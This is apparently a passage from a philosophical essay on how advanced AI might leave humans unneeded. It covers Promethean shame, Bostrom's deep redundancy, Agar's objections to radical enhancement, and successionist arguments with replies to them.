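Ruth has achieved something difficult, even though engines have been far better than humans for most of the time she was trying. Albert has the skill, but nobody needs him. By contrast, hospitals may badly need a man with a very rare blood type, even though he has never had to work at it. A vandal who burns down a library makes a large difference, but a harmful one.

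Being needed is an awkward thing to value for its own sake. A good doctor hopes people will stop getting ill, and good parents try to raise a child who can manage without them. Albert can reasonably regret losing a role he enjoyed and had worked hard for, but it would be strange for him to regret that patients no longer depend on him if they are better off.

Governments could try to keep people needed by holding technology back. Cordasco and Véliz (2025), in *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, argue that shielding people from AI to protect their self-esteem and the meaning of their work would ultimately fail. A translator who keeps her job only because the law forbids translation software knows that her clients would leave her if they could, so the job may not do much more for her self-esteem than unemployment would.

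Making a difference is harder to give up, at least where people's own lives are concerned. Most adults would not let their parents choose whom they marry, even if the parents would choose better, because they want the decision to be theirs. A community may feel the same about its laws, and even a machine that governed it perfectly would take something from it. Games and hobbies cannot replace having a say in these decisions.

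Rank seems to matter less than people feel it does. At most one person can be the best at anything, and the rest usually cope. But the feeling is powerful. Danaher cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people's self-esteem almost always comes from comparing themselves with others. Lee Sedol compared himself with AlphaGo and stopped playing, but chess professionals went on competing after computers surpassed them, perhaps because they mostly compare themselves with each other.

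### Ashamed of being human

The German philosopher Günther Anders described a similar feeling in *The Obsolescence of Man* (1956) and called it "Promethean shame". In the 1940s he had visited an exhibition of new machines in California with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought the friend was embarrassed by his clumsy body in front of such precise instruments. In Anders's view, people had once been proud of what they made, like Prometheus in the Greek myth, but were now ashamed that they had been born instead of manufactured.

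Anders noticed that some people responded by trying to make their bodies more like equipment, for instance by testing how much pressure or cold a pilot could stand. He saw this as going over to the machines' side. Musk's fear that an AI would find talking to a person "like talking to a tree" sounds rather like Promethean shame, and so does the wish to cure it with an implant.

An implant would be a poor cure for this shame, because the machines would keep improving and the person would soon have new reasons to be embarrassed. The shame also depends on seeing a machine as a rival, which is odd. Hardly anyone feels humiliated by a crane, though it can lift thousands of times as much as a person, because nobody competes with it. It is harder to see AI that way, because it talks and does things that people have long been proud of doing. Even so, learning to see AI more like a crane would not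 require brain surgery and might work better than an implant.

### When no effort is needed

Nick Bostrom goes further than Danaher in *Deep Utopia* (2024), where he imagines that technology has solved every practical problem. He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but still have useful things to do in their free time. In deep redundancy, they have nothing useful to do in their free time either. A pill would keep them fit better than going to the gym. They might enjoy choosing presents for their friends, but an AI would know what those friends wanted. A robot might even be more patient with children than their parents were.

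Boredom would be easy to fix in such a world, because people could alter their brains so that they never felt it. A lack of purpose would be harder to fix. It is difficult to put effort into something when pressing a button would give a better result, and a drug could make the effort feel worthwhile without making it worthwhile.

Bostrom thinks life could still be extremely good. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now, and their experiences could be full of beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that rule out shortcuts, as Suits's golfer does. Some readers will find an invented purpose a bit hollow, though climbers who already spend days walking up mountains that have a cable car might disagree.

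His most convincing source of purpose is other people. If a friend asks Ruth to sing at her wedding, a robot with a better voice can't take Ruth's place, because the friend wants Ruth. Similarly, a man who cooks his dead grandmother's recipe to honour her has a reason to do the chopping himself. People are still needed in these cases for who they are rather than how well they perform, and that need could survive any improvement in AI, unless people came to prefer AI friends to human ones.

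Merging could be a greater threat to the value of Ruth's performance. If an implant controlled her voice at the wedding, the result might be beautiful, but the friend might wonder how much of it was Ruth.

### When the cure causes the loss

Nicholas Agar, who advises healthy people against uploading, makes a more general objection to merging in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2013). He accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement, which would raise people's abilities far beyond anything now possible for humans. He thinks radical enhancement could destroy the value people find in their own achievements.

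Suppose a woman has trained for years to run a marathon in under four hours. A surgeon gives her new legs, and she finishes the next one in twenty minutes without getting out of breath. She is a far better runner by an objective measure, but she valued the marathon because it was hard for someone like her, and now it is easy. Agar also thinks that spectators care about athletes partly because they can imagine themselves in the athletes' place, and they could not imagine themselves in hers.

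She could look for something harder, perhaps a race across a continent. Supporters of enhancement can fairly say that children give up their games as they grow up and find better ones. Ruth would not want to go back to noughts and crosses to enjoy the challenge again. If difficulty is what matters, an enhanced mind should be able to find plenty of it.

Agar answers that the new challenges might mean a lot to the enhanced person but nothing to the person deciding whether to become her. He compares radical enhancement to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with copies that are content with the change. The copies' contentment gives no one a reason to volunteer to be replaced. Someone who has changed radically may be equally pleased with the result, but only because the change altered what she cares about.

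This is a good reason to distrust glowing reports from people who have merged, but it proves less than Agar needs. Education also changes what people care about, and an adult who learns to love opera hasn't been harmed the way a victim of body snatchers has. Agar can reply that education is gradual and leaves most of a person's other attachments in place. If so, the danger lies in the speed and size of the change, and a slow merger that left friendships and tastes alone might be acceptable. But people who merged that slowly would probably fall behind AI, which defeats the purpose if they merged to keep up.

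People could also look for value where machines don't compete. Danaher notes that Agar later recommended a "social economy" for humans alongside a digital one. It would consist of jobs, such as nursing or teaching, in which people want to deal with another person. That would keep some people needed without implants, as long as customers still want a human.

### Whether people should make way

Everything so far assumes that it would be bad if humans stopped mattering. Successionists disagree, and would be content for digital minds to replace humanity. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected such minds to carry on from humans as children carry on from their parents. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, said in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, that people should prepare for the change instead of resisting it. According to the physicist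 Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), Google co-founder Larry Page argued at a party that digital life is the natural next step in cosmic evolution, and accused Musk of being "speciesist" for worrying about humans. Page's view is known mainly from other people's accounts.

The most persuasive argument for succession appeals to impartial value.

1. What matters is how good lives are, and not what kind of body or species they belong to.
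2. Digital minds could have better lives than humans, and many more of them could exist.
3. So a future that belonged to digital minds could be much better than a human one.
4. People should therefore accept such a future, even if it leaves no place for them.

The first premise has a good deal of historical support. People once thought that the suffering of foreigners or animals hardly counted, and most people now regard that view as a prejudice. Parents can love an adopted child as much as one who shares their genes, so perhaps they could also love a child made of electronic parts. If that child's life were as rich as a human life, it would be hard to explain why it should count for less.

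Sutton also argues that succession is more or less inevitable. He reasons that nobody can make the whole world agree on a policy, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build minds greater than ours, and that the most intelligent minds will tend to gain resources and power. Even if he is right, this does not make succession good, just as the fact that everyone eventually dies does not remove people's reasons to avoid fatal accidents.

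The philosopher Bernard Williams replied to the impartial argument in his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. Williams thought that a human who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would have misunderstood something, and that it would be fair to ask that person, "Which side are you on?" People may care specially about humanity, as they do about their families, without claiming that humans are worth more from the point of view of the universe.

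Racists also prefer their own group, so anyone who defends loyalty to humanity has to say what makes it better. One answer is that loyalty has limits. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter's education, but he may not injure another girl to get his daughter a place at a school. Similarly, humans could be entitled to refuse to be replaced, but not to mistreat digital minds that already exist.

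The second premise assumes that digital minds would have experiences. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* of a future with astonishing technology and nobody conscious to enjoy it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. If digital minds turned out to have no experiences, successionists would have exchanged every human life for nothing of value, and could not undo it. An AI's claim to be conscious would not settle the question any more than an upload's would, so people have good reason to wait until they understand consciousness much better.

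Hardly anyone has agreed to succession, either. Moravec's comparison with children fits less well here, because parents usually choose to have children, and the children don't normally displace them while they are still alive. A few companies are building the mind children, while billions of people who had no part in the decision would make way for them. Successionists could reply that no generation asks permission before it changes the world for the next one, but previous generations expected to leave human descendants.

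Merging may not satisfy either side for long, even though it might look like a fair compromise. Sutton counts enhanced humans among the possible successors, but if digital minds are just as valuable as people, a successionist has no reason to insist that successors keep a human part. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec expected uploaded people to replace their slow human parts one after another in order to compete, until little of the human was left. Someone loyal to humanity would presumably want the process to stop well before then.

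The argument also goes wrong between its third and fourth steps, because a future can contain a great many digital minds and still have room for people. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom compare giving digital minds all resources with giving them 99.99% and leaving 0.01% for humans. From an impartial point of view, the second option is almost exactly as good as the first. If the economy had grown to 100,000 times its present size, the human share would be ten times as large as the whole economy today. Humans would matter very little in such a world, but they could live well as long as the digital minds kept to the arrangement.
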